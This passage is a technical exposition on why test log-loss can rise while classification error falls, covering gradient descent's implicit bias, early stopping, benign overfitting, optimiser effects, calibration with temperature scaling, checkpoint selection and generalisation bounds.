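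The loss on correct answers was already 0.061, so it could fall only slightly, while the loss on each remaining mistake nearly doubled. With a constant error rate, the average loss would rise between these two steps if more than about 2% of the answers were wrong.

Soudry and colleagues prove that the test loss grows if ŵ misclassifies at least one test point. They also argue that the test error should fall on many data sets because the margin on the training data keeps improving, but their theorem does not bound the error rate.

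### The CIFAR-10 run

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set). They checked it on held-out validation images during training.

| Epoch | Weight norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
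| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell by 3.5 percentage points. The loss also grew at roughly the predicted speed. If we plot it against the logarithm of the epoch, the middle four values lie within 0.08 of a straight line through the first and last.

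The run is weaker evidence that a growing margin lowered the error. By epoch 400 the validation error had already fallen to 9.1%, and the network still misclassified a few training images, so most of the improvement came while it was still learning to fit the training set. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, with no training errors left, the validation error fell by only 0.02 percentage points, or two images in ten thousand, while the validation loss rose by 0.17.

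From the theory and this run, Soudry and colleagues draw a practical rule. Engineers often stop training when the validation loss starts to rise or the training loss levels off, and in this run the first of these habits would have ended training at an error rate above 10%. They recommend watching the validation error instead. The rule suits someone who needs only the labels. (How to choose a stopping point when the probabilities matter too is a question for the next section.)

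### When the labels are noisy

With noisy labels, the validation error can stop falling and start rising. Wu and colleagues study inputs from a Gaussian distribution, with labels that follow a logistic model with true weights w*. The labels are random given the input, so even w* makes mistakes at a constant rate. The inputs vary in at least as many directions as there are training examples, so a linear classifier can fit any training labels, including those w* gets wrong, although no linear classifier separates the population.

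In one simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the excess log-loss and the excess error both fell at first, then rose as gradient descent approached interpolation. Someone following the advice of Soudry and colleagues would have stopped in time because the validation error would have risen, but someone who expected the error to keep improving after the training error reached zero would have trained for too long.

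Their theorems describe when to stop. In the simplest version, gradient descent stops at the first step where its training loss is no higher than that of w*. A much lower training loss than that would mean that the classifier was fitting noise. What makes the rule work is an inequality that holds for gradient descent with step size s and any comparison vector u:

‖w_t − u‖² / (2st) + L_train(w_t) ≤ L_train(u) + ‖u‖² / (2st)

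As long as the training loss at w_t is at least that of u, we can drop both losses and keep ‖w_t − u‖ ≤ ‖u‖, so the norm of w_t is at most 2‖u‖. By standard results, the training loss of weight vectors this short is close to their population loss. If u is w*, or a version of w* that keeps only its most important components, the excess log-loss tends to zero as the number of examples grows, and the excess error does too, by the square-root bound.

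If training never stops, the test log-loss goes to infinity. The direction of the weight vector w settles while its norm keeps growing, so nearly all the predicted probabilities tend to 0 or 1, although the true ones lie in between. Wu and colleagues prove that the mean squared difference between predicted and true probabilities stays above a positive constant.

Dividing the weights by a large number would cure the infinite loss, but it would leave every decision as it was. So Wu and colleagues also ask how many errors an interpolating classifier must make, whatever its scale and however someone found it. Their lower bound applies to a particular class of problems:

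- The true signal involves only k of the independent directions in which the inputs vary, and its strength lies between two constants.
- The number of examples n is at least a constant times k ln k.
- The number of directions in which the inputs vary is of order n ln n.

In this setting, with high probability, every linear classifier that fits all n training labels has an excess error of at least a constant times 1/√(ln n). This lower bound shrinks so slowly that more data hardly helps. Halving it requires quadrupling ln n, which means going from a thousand examples to 10¹². With early-stopped gradient descent, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially as the target excess error shrinks.

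Wu and colleagues conjecture that the maximum-margin separator's excess error may not go to zero when the variances of the inputs fall off quickly, but nobody has proved this. They also show that early stopping resembles adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. With λ = 1/(st), the penalised solution points within 45 degrees of the weights after t steps, and the two norms differ by a factor of less than 3.5.

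### Flipped labels and the best possible rate

Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, ask whether any method can do better than early stopping. In their model, the inputs form two Gaussian clouds with centres μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. Each example gets the label of its cloud, which is then flipped at random with probability p < 1/2. The classifier with the fewest errors is linear, with weights w* = Σ⁻¹μ.

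Logistic regression cannot represent the true probabilities here when p is above zero, because random flips keep the probability of each label between p and 1 − p, while a linear classifier's probabilities range from 0 to 1. Minimising log-loss over a model class that is too small can produce a classifier that makes terrible decisions, as the earlier example with outliers showed. That does not happen in this model, because the linear classifier with the lowest population log-loss is w* multiplied by a positive number no greater than 2, so it makes the same decisions as w*.

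The rule is to stop training at the first step where the norm of w_t reaches 4‖w*‖. By then, the training loss is at least as low as that of the best linear classifier, and the norm is still bounded.

To turn a low log-loss into a low error rate, Buna and colleagues could not use the square-root bound, which stays above zero even with unlimited data when the model class cannot represent the true probabilities. They prove a replacement for linear classifiers whose norm is at most 4‖w*‖ + 1. If such a classifier's log-loss is close enough to that of the best linear classifier, then

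excess error ≤ constant × (log-loss − lowest log-loss of any linear classifier)

The constant depends on μ, Σ and p, but not on n. The bound has no square root because both sides shrink at the same rate. In a Gaussian mixture, the error rate is a smooth function of the boundary's direction, minimised at w*, so tilting the boundary by a small angle θ adds order θ² to the error. The population log-loss curves upwards around its own minimum, so the same tilt adds at least order θ² to the log-loss. The examples that make the general square-root bound tight put a large mass of inputs just to one side of the decision boundary, which a Gaussian mixture cannot do.

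How fast the excess error can fall depends on the *spectrum* of the inputs, which is the list of their variances along independent directions, from largest to smallest. If the i-th variance falls like i^(−2a), with a above 1/2, early-stopped gradient descent has an excess error of order n^(−2a/(2a+1)). If the variances fall exponentially, the excess error is of order (log n)/n. Buna and colleagues prove that these rates are minimax, meaning that no method can improve on them by more than a constant factor for every possible μ.

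Interpolation does much worse when the number of features d is only of order n log n. Every linear classifier that fits all the training labels then has an excess error of at least order 1/log n. Unlike the bound of Wu and colleagues, this bound does not require the signal to be confined to a few directions. With a = 1, early stopping gives a rate of n^(−2/3), so 32 times as much data cuts the excess error by a factor of ten. Reducing the 1/log n lower bound by the same factor would require increasing the sample size from n to n^10.

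Like Wu and colleagues' rule, the norm-based stopping rule depends on the unknown w*, so nobody can apply it directly. Buna and colleagues describe their stopping time as an existence result. They add that rules based only on the data are understood best for regression, where training and testing use the same loss.

### When fitting noise does little harm

These lower bounds do not cover every noisy problem. In the Gaussian mixture, the floor for interpolating classifiers is of order n/d when the number of features, d, far exceeds the number of examples, n. This floor is about 1/log n when d is near n log n, but only about 1/n when d is near n², which is too low to matter much.

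Other theorists have proved that the maximum-margin separator can classify new data well in such high dimensions even after fitting wrong labels, which they call *benign overfitting*. In *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025) model each input as a class centre plus a random part. They show that overfitting can be benign when the random parts of different training examples are nearly orthogonal (at right angles to one another).

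Near-orthogonality helps because each training example has a direction almost to itself. The classifier can fit a flipped label by adding a component along that example's direction. A new input barely extends in that direction, so its prediction barely changes. If a few directions hold most of the variance instead, all inputs share them, and fitting one wrong label also changes the predictions for other inputs.

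The spectrum and the dimension together determine which situation applies. When the features are independent, with equal variances and bounded fourth moments, Hashimoto and colleagues' condition for near-orthogonality requires a dimension of order n². When the variances differ, many of them must still be of similar size. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) extends the analysis to inputs with a few very large variances, provided that a long tail of small, similar variances follows. An interpolating linear classifier can then have a test error close to zero on unflipped labels, even though a small constant share of the training labels is wrong.

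Taken together, the results for gradient descent on linearly separable training data look like this:

| Data | Test log-loss late in training | Test error late in training |
|---|---|---|
| No noise: a linear boundary separates the whole population | Grows like log t if the maximum-margin separator makes any test mistakes | Often still falls, though without a general guarantee |
| Noise, with d of order n log n | Grows without limit | Excess error has a floor of order 1/log n in the Gaussian mixture, and can rise before it gets there |
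| Noise, with d far above n and many similar variances | Grows without limit | Can approach the lowest possible error |

"Noise" in the table includes overlapping classes, since the lower bound of Buna and colleagues holds even when p is zero. Test log-loss can rise in all three rows, so a rise alone does not show whether further training is improving the decisions, worsening them or leaving them unchanged. CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels, which may partly explain why the error in the 2017 run did not start to rise.

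### Deep networks

The theorem of Soudry and colleagues covers deep networks only in special cases, such as when a single layer is trained while the others stay fixed and no ReLU unit switches on or off. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range, including networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and many common activation functions. Its analysis applies to two-label problems with the exponential loss, which behaves like log-loss when margins are large.

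Their networks have an order r, so multiplying all the weights by a large number c multiplies the scores by roughly c^r. With very small steps, the norm of the weights grows like (log t)^(1/r) once the training loss is low enough. The scores therefore grow like log t, just as in the linear case, and the training loss falls like 1/t apart from logarithmic factors. The direction of the weights also converges. If a network with weights in that limiting direction misclassifies a test point, the log-loss on that point should grow like log t.

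The result is weaker on which network training finds. The limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the margin (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, conditions). These conditions identify the maximum-margin separator for a linear classifier, but many solutions can satisfy them for a deep network, and some may have margins far below the maximum. So the argument that the scores grow carries over to deep networks better than the argument that the error rate falls.

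Recent experiments are consistent with the explanation based on growing scores. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with several optimisers and tracked the gap between confidence and accuracy. On the training images, the gap shrank late in training as the margins grew. On test images it did not shrink reliably, and in some runs it widened. The most extreme results came from Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of its updates across the directions of each weight matrix. Networks trained with Muon had unusually large training margins and almost no confidence gap on the training set, but were severely overconfident on the test set. Test loss and accuracy also diverge in larger models. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), a language model with a billion parameters was trained for 64 passes over the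 same text, and it kept improving at multiple-choice questions after its validation loss had started to rise.

### Adam and other optimisers

Most large networks are trained with Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Soudry and colleagues gave an example in which Adam fitted all the training data but did not converge to the separator that gradient descent finds.

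Gradient descent maximises the smallest margin relative to the Euclidean norm of the weights. Later work found that Adam, when it uses the whole training set at each step, instead maximises the smallest margin relative to the max-norm, which is the size of the largest single weight. This result leaves out ε, a small constant that real implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With ε included, the gradients eventually become much smaller than ε, so Adam's updates become proportional to the gradient and the limit is the Euclidean separator, as with gradient descent.

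Fan and Szepesvári (2026) calculate how long the change takes in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*. If the step size falls like 1/√t, the updates become gradient-like after on the order of (log(1/ε))² steps. The classifier takes far longer to change, because its weights are already large and each further update is small. The number of steps it needs to reach a given Euclidean margin above that of any max-norm solution grows like a power of 1/ε. In their simulations with ε = 10⁻¹¹, more than 83% of the gap between the two margins remained after the updates had become gradient-like. A common default for ε is 10⁻⁸, so a training run of ordinary length may well end near the max-norm separator.

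Depending on the data, the late move from one separator to the other can lower or raise the test error. The test log-loss can still grow in either case, because the norm must go to infinity as the training loss goes to zero. It may grow faster at first, while Adam's updates keep a roughly constant size. Until the gradients shrink to the size of ε, the weights grow with the sum of the step sizes, which is like √t for this schedule, so the log-loss on a persistent mistake would also grow like √t.

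*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the max-norm result to some deep networks, for Adam without ε. For Muon, the relevant norm is the largest factor by which any weight matrix can stretch a vector. As with gradient descent, the limits are guaranteed only to be KKT points. The theorems also assume that the learning rate decays, that the direction of the weights converges and that the activation functions are smooth, which excludes the ordinary ReLU.

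These results for Adam all use the whole training set at every step, while in practice each step uses a small batch. Small batches don't change which separator gradient descent converges to, but they can change which one Adam converges to. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) construct a family of data sets on which Adam converges to the max-norm separator when each step uses all the examples, and to the Euclidean one when each step uses a single example.

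Batch size can greatly affect test error. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks*, analyse a two-layer convolutional network trained with Adam on artificial images. Each image has one patch with a feature shared by its whole class and one patch of noise that is mostly unique to that image. Training error reaches zero with both large and small batches. With large batches, however, the network gets there by memorising the noise, and its test error is no better than guessing. With small batches, test error is close to zero, because the shared feature appears in every batch and the network keeps learning it. Each image's noise appears only occasionally, and between appearances a small penalty on the weights erases what the network had memorised.

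Tang and colleagues found a milder version of this on CIFAR-10, where the test error of two standard networks rose sharply once the batch size passed a threshold. They acknowledge that their two-layer theory does not explain why some modern image networks train well with large batches.

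## How confidence and correctness separate inside the log-loss

When test log-loss rises while test error holds steady or falls, the model's probabilities are getting worse but its decisions are not. Expected log-loss is the sum of a *calibration error* and a *refinement error*, which help tell these changes apart. Calibration error arises when the model's probabilities do not match the observed frequencies. Refinement error is what would remain after the best possible correction of the probabilities. Sanders introduced a split of this kind for squared error in 1963, and Bröcker extended it in 2009 to log-loss and every other *proper* loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities.

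### Deriving the split

Suppose the model gives the same probabilities q_1, …, q_K to a whole group of inputs, and let c_k be the share of the group whose true label is k. The average log-loss in the group is −Σ c_k ln q_k. The algebra that gave the lowest possible log-loss works here too:

−Σ c_k ln q_k = Σ c_k ln(c_k / q_k) − Σ c_k ln c_k

The first term on the right is the KL divergence of the stated probabilities from the actual frequencies, and the second is the entropy of the labels within the group. Averaging both over all the groups gives

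L = calibration error + refinement error

Suppose a recalibration replaces each set of probabilities q with another set that depends only on q. Within a group, the log-loss is lowest when the new probabilities equal c, which makes the first term zero. The refinement error is therefore the lowest log-loss that any recalibration can reach, and the calibration error is how much the best recalibration reduces the log-loss. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves this for all proper losses.

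The refinement error can't be lower than L*, the conditional entropy of the label given the input. It is higher if the model gives the same probabilities to inputs whose true probabilities differ, and the amount by which it exceeds L* is called the *grouping loss*. The excess log-loss ΔL is therefore the calibration error plus the grouping loss.

In the following invented example, a spam filter has sorted 1,000 emails and uses only three different probabilities (figures rounded).

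| Stated probability of spam | Emails | Actual share of spam | Log-loss | Calibration part | Refinement part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 0.90 | 0.470 | 0.144 | 0.325 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.696 | 0.023 | 0.673 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 0.05 | 0.240 | 0.041 | 0.199 |
| All emails | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.423 | 0.079 | 0.344 |

The filter makes 40 mistakes in the first group, 80 in the second and 20 in the third, so its error rate is 14%. Replacing the predicted probabilities of 0.99, 0.70 and 0.01 with 0.90, 0.60 and 0.05 lowers the log-loss from 0.423 to 0.344. None of these changes crosses 1/2, so the error rate stays at 14%. If only 45% of the second group had been spam, the best recalibration would have reversed the decision for that group and also removed some errors.

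A perfectly calibrated model can be useless as a classifier. A filter that gave each of these emails a spam probability of 0.5 would have no calibration error, because half of them are spam. But its refinement error would be ln 2, or about 0.693, and it would be wrong half the time.

### Temperature scaling

A real network gives almost every input different probabilities, so a flexible enough recalibration would memorise the sample used to fit it. Engineers therefore use corrections with few parameters. The most popular is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a single positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident and one below 1 makes it more confident. Temperature scaling does not change which class the model predicts, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number preserves their order.

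To choose T, engineers minimise log-loss on a held-out calibration set while keeping the network's weights fixed. With β = 1/T, the quantity to minimise is

L(β) = average of [ln Σ exp(βz_k) − βz_y]

and its slope is

dL/dβ = average of [Σ p_k z_k − z_y]

where p_k are the probabilities at the current β. The slope compares the score the model expects the true label to have, according to its own probabilities, with the score the true label really has. An overconfident model expects too high a score, so the slope is positive and the fit lowers β. The second derivative is the average variance of the scores under the model's probabilities. It is never negative, so L(β) is convex and a simple search finds its minimum. There, the log-loss on the calibration set equals the average entropy of the model's own predictions, so the model is on average exactly as uncertain as it should be.

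In the spam example, the best temperature is about 1.84. It changes the three probabilities to 0.924, 0.613 and 0.076 and lowers the log-loss to 0.348, which removes 95% of the calibration error. The rest remains because 0.99 and 0.01 are equally far from 1/2, so no single temperature can move the first to 0.90 and the second to 0.05.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if a method multiplies the vector of scores by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and never changes the top-ranked label, then it gives the same probabilities as temperature scaling. Besides rescaling, the matrix can only add the same amount to every score, and the softmax cancels that out. A more flexible linear correction would therefore change some decisions, so a more flexible method that preserves them all has to be nonlinear.

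Mattei and Loureiro also describe a case where the fit fails. If the model makes no mistakes on the calibration set, its log-loss keeps falling as β grows, so the best temperature is zero. If the set has no mistakes only because it is small, temperature scaling makes overconfidence worse. One remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1. Berta and colleagues instead mix a small share of the uniform distribution, 1/(N + 1) for N calibration examples, into the scaled probabilities.

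### The experiments of 2017

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the accurate image classifiers of the time were badly overconfident, and temperature scaling then became the standard remedy. In one experiment, they trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. When they cut the learning rate by a factor of ten at epoch 250, test error and test log-loss both dropped immediately. For the rest of the run, the network overfitted to the log-loss, but its test error fell from 29% to 27%.

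Guo and colleagues measured calibration with the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which differs from the calibration error in the split. They sorted test predictions into 15 bins by confidence, the probability of the top-ranked label. The ECE is the average absolute difference between a bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, with each bin weighted by its number of predictions. For the spam filter above, the ECE is 7.2%.

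The table gives some of their test results before and after temperature scaling. Reuters is a set of news articles in eight categories.

| Data and network | Error rate, before and after | ECE before | ECE after | Log-loss before | Log-loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 | 44.92% | 4.85% | 2.02% | 1.664 | 1.656 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.498 | 1.044 |
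| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.329 | 0.210 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 22.31% | 5.48% | 1.86% | 0.896 | 0.866 |
| Reuters, word-averaging network | 2.97% | 0.85% | 0.91% | 0.102 | 0.099 |

On CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 made far fewer errors than the older LeNet-5, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was more than three times as high. Dividing ResNet-110's logits by a single fitted constant removed 30% of its log-loss without changing any of its predicted classes. Guo and colleagues concluded that such networks gain accuracy "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". That seems too strong, given how easy the probabilities were to repair. Most of the miscalibration came from the wrong overall scale of the logits, as one would expect if the growth of the weights late in training caused it.

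Matrix scaling, which fits a full matrix and a constant vector, did much worse. With 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters, but the validation set had only 5,000 images. It raised ResNet-110's ECE to 25.49% and its error rate to 38.77%.

The lower log-loss L also gives a tighter bound on the error rate E, because the inequality E ≤ L / ln 2 holds at every temperature and E does not change with temperature. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the bound falls from 47% to 30%, still far above the actual error rate of 6.21%.

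### What has changed since

Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, which suggested that calibration would worsen as models grew. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested this on 180 image models from 16 families. The most recent families, including the non-convolutional Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were highly accurate and well calibrated. They remained better calibrated than older families after temperature scaling, so the overall scale of their logits did not fully explain their advantage.

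Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones, though also more accurate. The amount of pretraining data did not explain the differences in calibration between families. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one residual network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and after temperature scaling the versions' ECEs were 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. They suspect that architecture matters most but did not isolate the feature responsible.

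Overconfidence still occurs, however. Berta and colleagues note that large models which see their training data only once are often well calibrated, but fine-tuning usually makes several passes over a smaller data set and can bring overconfidence back. Models for tabular data also usually train for many passes.

Theorists have begun to work out when low error and good calibration occur together. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, study problems with two labels, coded as y = 0 or 1. The smooth calibration error, which doesn't use bins, is the largest possible average of h(p)(y − p), where p is the model's probability of label 1 and h is any function that stays between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than p does. If the model is calibrated, y − p averages to zero at every value of p, so the average of h(p)(y − p) is zero for every h.

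The residual y − p is also minus the derivative of log-loss with respect to the score. Making these derivatives small on the training set therefore makes the smooth calibration error small there too. Futami and Nitanda prove that the error's population value exceeds its training value by at most a term that grows with the complexity of the model class and shrinks with the number of examples. A network that has memorised its training set has residuals near zero there, so any overconfidence on new data has to come from the gap between the two values.

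For gradient-boosted trees, which add one small decision tree at a time, they prove that the smooth calibration error on the training set decreases as training proceeds. For kernel boosting and two-layer networks, they assume a condition on the margin and give numbers of examples and training steps that suffice to bring both the error rate and the smooth calibration error below any chosen level. These results require limits on complexity as well as a good fit, so they do not guarantee calibration for a large network trained for as long as possible.

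It is still unclear why a single temperature works so well. Mattei and Loureiro point out that even in very simple problems the best recalibration is generally nonlinear.

### Which checkpoint to keep

During training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and keep the one that does best on validation data. They can rank checkpoints by log-loss, by error rate, or by log-loss after fitting a temperature to each one. Berta and colleagues recommend the last method, which estimates the refinement error. They argue that validation log-loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, which reach their minima at different times, so the checkpoint with the lowest log-loss is best for neither. Since a temperature can remove most of the calibration error afterwards, in their view training should aim only to reduce refinement error.

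They tested the idea by training ResNet-18 ten times on each of three image sets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Each run lasted 300 epochs, with a tenth of the training images held out for validation. They applied temperature scaling to every model they selected, so differences in the test results below come only from the choice of checkpoint.

| Data | Checkpoint chosen by | Test log-loss | Test error |
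|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Validation log-loss | 0.161 | 5.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Validation error | 0.155 | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Log-loss after temperature scaling | 0.154 | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Validation log-loss | 1.015 | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Validation error | 1.001 | 26.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Log-loss after temperature scaling | 0.983 | 27.0% |
| SVHN | Validation log-loss | 0.120 | 3.1% |
| SVHN | Validation error | 0.124 | 3.1% |
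| SVHN | Log-loss after temperature scaling | 0.119 | 3.0% |

On CIFAR-10, choosing by raw log-loss lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. On CIFAR-100, choosing by log-loss after temperature scaling lowered the test log-loss by about 3%, but the differences in error were no larger than the variation between runs.

Berta and colleagues also compared the criteria on 196 tabular data sets, with boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. On the 65 sets with at least 10,000 examples, choosing by log-loss after temperature scaling improved the final log-loss in most cases. It often gave lower error than choosing by raw log-loss, and sometimes lower error than choosing by validation error. Noise in the validation error could explain that last result. With 1,600 validation examples and an error rate of 10%, the measured error has a standard error of 0.75 percentage points, so a checkpoint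 may have made the fewest validation mistakes by chance. Log-loss also reflects how narrowly the model was right or wrong, which the error rate ignores. On smaller data sets, the results were too noisy to show clearly which form of log-loss was better.

On average, selecting by raw log-loss gave the earliest checkpoint, selecting by log-loss after temperature scaling gave a later one, and selecting by validation error gave a late one. The gap between the criteria can widen when labels are wrong. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 on versions of CIFAR-10 in which people had mislabelled about 0%, 17% or 40% of the images. With more noise, overfitting was much more severe in test loss than in test error, and the two could reach their best values at different epochs. Temperature scaling realigned the two curves.

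Temperature scaling can't change which checkpoint has the fewest errors, but other corrections after training can. In an experiment by Ranjan and colleagues with 40% noise, a single network's error was lowest around epoch 5. When they averaged each network's weights over all epochs so far and combined eight such networks, the ensemble's error was lowest around epoch 60. On a set of satellite images, choosing the epoch by the ensemble's performance instead of the single networks' lowered the ensemble's test error by more than three percentage points. So it makes sense to compare checkpoints after applying the corrections that will be used in practice.

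### Regularising for loss or for error

The same choice arises when engineers tune a penalty on the size of the weights. Guo and colleagues trained a residual network on CIFAR-100 and found that calibration kept improving as they strengthened the penalty well past the value that gave the best accuracy.

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, analysed this conflict in a simplified two-layer network with two labels and a fixed, random first layer. They compared the regularisation penalty that minimises test error with the one that minimises test log-loss. The first gave a slightly more accurate but consistently overconfident classifier. The second gave better calibration, though the classifier went from overconfident to underconfident as the number of parameters grew.

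Temperature scaling nearly removed the conflict. At a predicted probability of 75%, both classifiers were then within about 0.1 percentage points of the true average, and the error-tuned classifier kept its lower error. Clarté and colleagues also measured how much the best achievable predictions vary among inputs to which a classifier assigns the same probability. After temperature scaling, this variance was lower for the error-tuned classifier, so tuning for error had not made its probabilities less informative. The analysis assumes Gaussian inputs and an untrained first layer, so it may not carry over to every deep network, but it is consistent with the case for correcting confidence last.

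The best-supported procedure for someone who will use the probabilities is to choose both the checkpoint and the penalty by log-loss after temperature scaling, and to keep the fitted temperature. Fitting and scoring the temperature on the same validation set is usually harmless because the temperature is a single number. Berta and colleagues found that this worked as well as cross-validation in their tabular experiments. Someone who needs only the labels can choose by validation error if the validation set is large. If the set is small, they can check the validation error against the log-loss after temperature scaling. Raw validation log-loss makes most sense for a model whose probabilities will be used without correction.

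### Why refinement error is not the error rate

In one idealised setting, refinement error and error rate always rank models in the same order. It is the Gaussian mixture that Buna and colleagues studied (centres ±μ, covariance matrix Σ), with equally common classes and no flipped labels. A linear classifier's score w·x then has mean w·μ in one class and −w·μ in the other, with the same variance v = wᵀΣw in both. Dividing one Gaussian density by the other shows that at a score of z, the true log-odds of the first class are

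2(w·μ)z / v

These log-odds are the score times a constant, so temperature scaling removes the whole calibration error if w·μ is positive. Berta and colleagues show that the remaining error, called the refinement error, depends on w only through the ratio (w·μ)/√v. The error rate depends on the same ratio, and both errors fall as the ratio rises.

In this model, the calibration and refinement errors of logistic regression with a penalty on the weights generally reached their minima at different penalties. Choosing the penalty that minimised refinement error cut the final log-loss by 2% in one example and by up to 25% in others. Calibration error usually reached its minimum first when most features were equally informative, but refinement error did when there were a few good features among many poor ones, so choosing by refinement does not always mean training for longer.

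Outside this setting, a low refinement error still limits the error rate. Take two labels and a perfectly recalibrated model, and let c be the probability of the first label in a group. The error rate in the group is min(c, 1 − c), and the entropy is at least 2 ln 2 times that, because the entropy curve lies above the straight lines that join its peak at c = 1/2 to its zeros at 0 and 1. Averaging over the groups gives

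error rate ≤ refinement error / (2 ln 2)

This bound is half as large as the general bound, E ≤ L / ln 2. For the spam filter, it gives a maximum error rate of 24.8%, while the actual rate is 14%.

Refinement error can fall while the error rate stays the same. Suppose a calibrated model gives its chosen label a probability of 0.8 on every example. Further training splits these examples into two equal groups, with the label right 70% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The refinement error falls from 0.500 to 0.468, but the model still picks the same labels and is wrong on 20% of examples. Something similar may have happened on CIFAR-100, where choosing by refinement improved the log-loss but not the accuracy.

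Log-loss and accuracy can rank two calibrated models in opposite orders. One model always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.8. The other is certain and always right on half the examples, and gives its chosen label a probability of 0.56 on the rest. The second model has a lower refinement error, 0.343, but is wrong on 22% of examples, compared with 20% for the first. Neither model has any calibration error, so recalibration would not give the more accurate model the lower log-loss.

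## How standard generalisation bounds handle the two losses

A validation set is enough to choose between checkpoints. Theorists also want guarantees that they can compute from the training data alone. A *generalisation bound* is a guarantee of this kind: it limits how much worse a model can do on the population than on its training set. Most bounds compare one loss with itself, either population error E with training error E_train, or population log-loss L with training log-loss L_train, so anyone who wants a bound for a real network has to work around the mismatch. (Vera and colleagues instead bound the mixed gap directly, through a likelihood ratio, which the next section explains.)

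### Why covering every model fails

Start with a model that someone fixed before looking at the data. Its training error is an average of n independent results, each 0 or 1, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray from its expected value. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E ≤ E_train + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the square root is 0.0055, or about half a percentage point.

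Training searches a huge number of candidate models for one that does well on a particular sample, so the chosen model's training error is an optimistic estimate of its error on new data. *Uniform-convergence bounds* allow for this by covering every candidate at once. Vera and colleagues give the general form. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between population and training loss is at most ε for all models in the class, where ε depends on the sample size n, δ and the complexity of the class. One common measure of complexity, Rademacher complexity, is how well the class can fit labels chosen by coin flips.

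Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found in 2016 that large networks can fit random labels perfectly. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) points out that, because of the same flexibility, some settings of the weights fit all the real training data and still give wrong labels on test data. A bound that covers every setting must cover those too, so its ε, the gap it allows between training and test error, must be close to 1.

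*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) calls a bound *vacuous* if its limit is trivial, such as an error rate above 100%. Lotfi and colleagues use a stricter standard, calling a bound vacuous unless it beats random guessing. With K equally likely labels, random guessing has an error rate of 1 − 1/K and a log-loss of ln K.

### Training on log-loss and bounding only the error

The simplest way to handle the mismatch is to leave log-loss out of the bound. A bound that holds for all models at once also holds for the one training selects, however it was selected. Engineers can therefore train on log-loss, count the training errors and put that count into a bound on the error rate. To get a useful number, they need a bound whose penalty is smaller for the trained network than for the worst network in the class.

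*Compression bounds* do this with a *prior*, a probability P(h) that the theorist assigns to every possible model h before seeing the data. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each model separately, with a failure probability of δP(h). These failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every model satisfies

E ≤ E_train + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Lotfi and colleagues give more prior probability to models with short descriptions. If a model compresses to C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. With 50,000 examples, the penalty is 0.24, or 24 percentage points, for a model that compresses to 1,000 bytes, and about 15, or 1,500 percentage points, for a model with a million uncompressed 32-bit weights.

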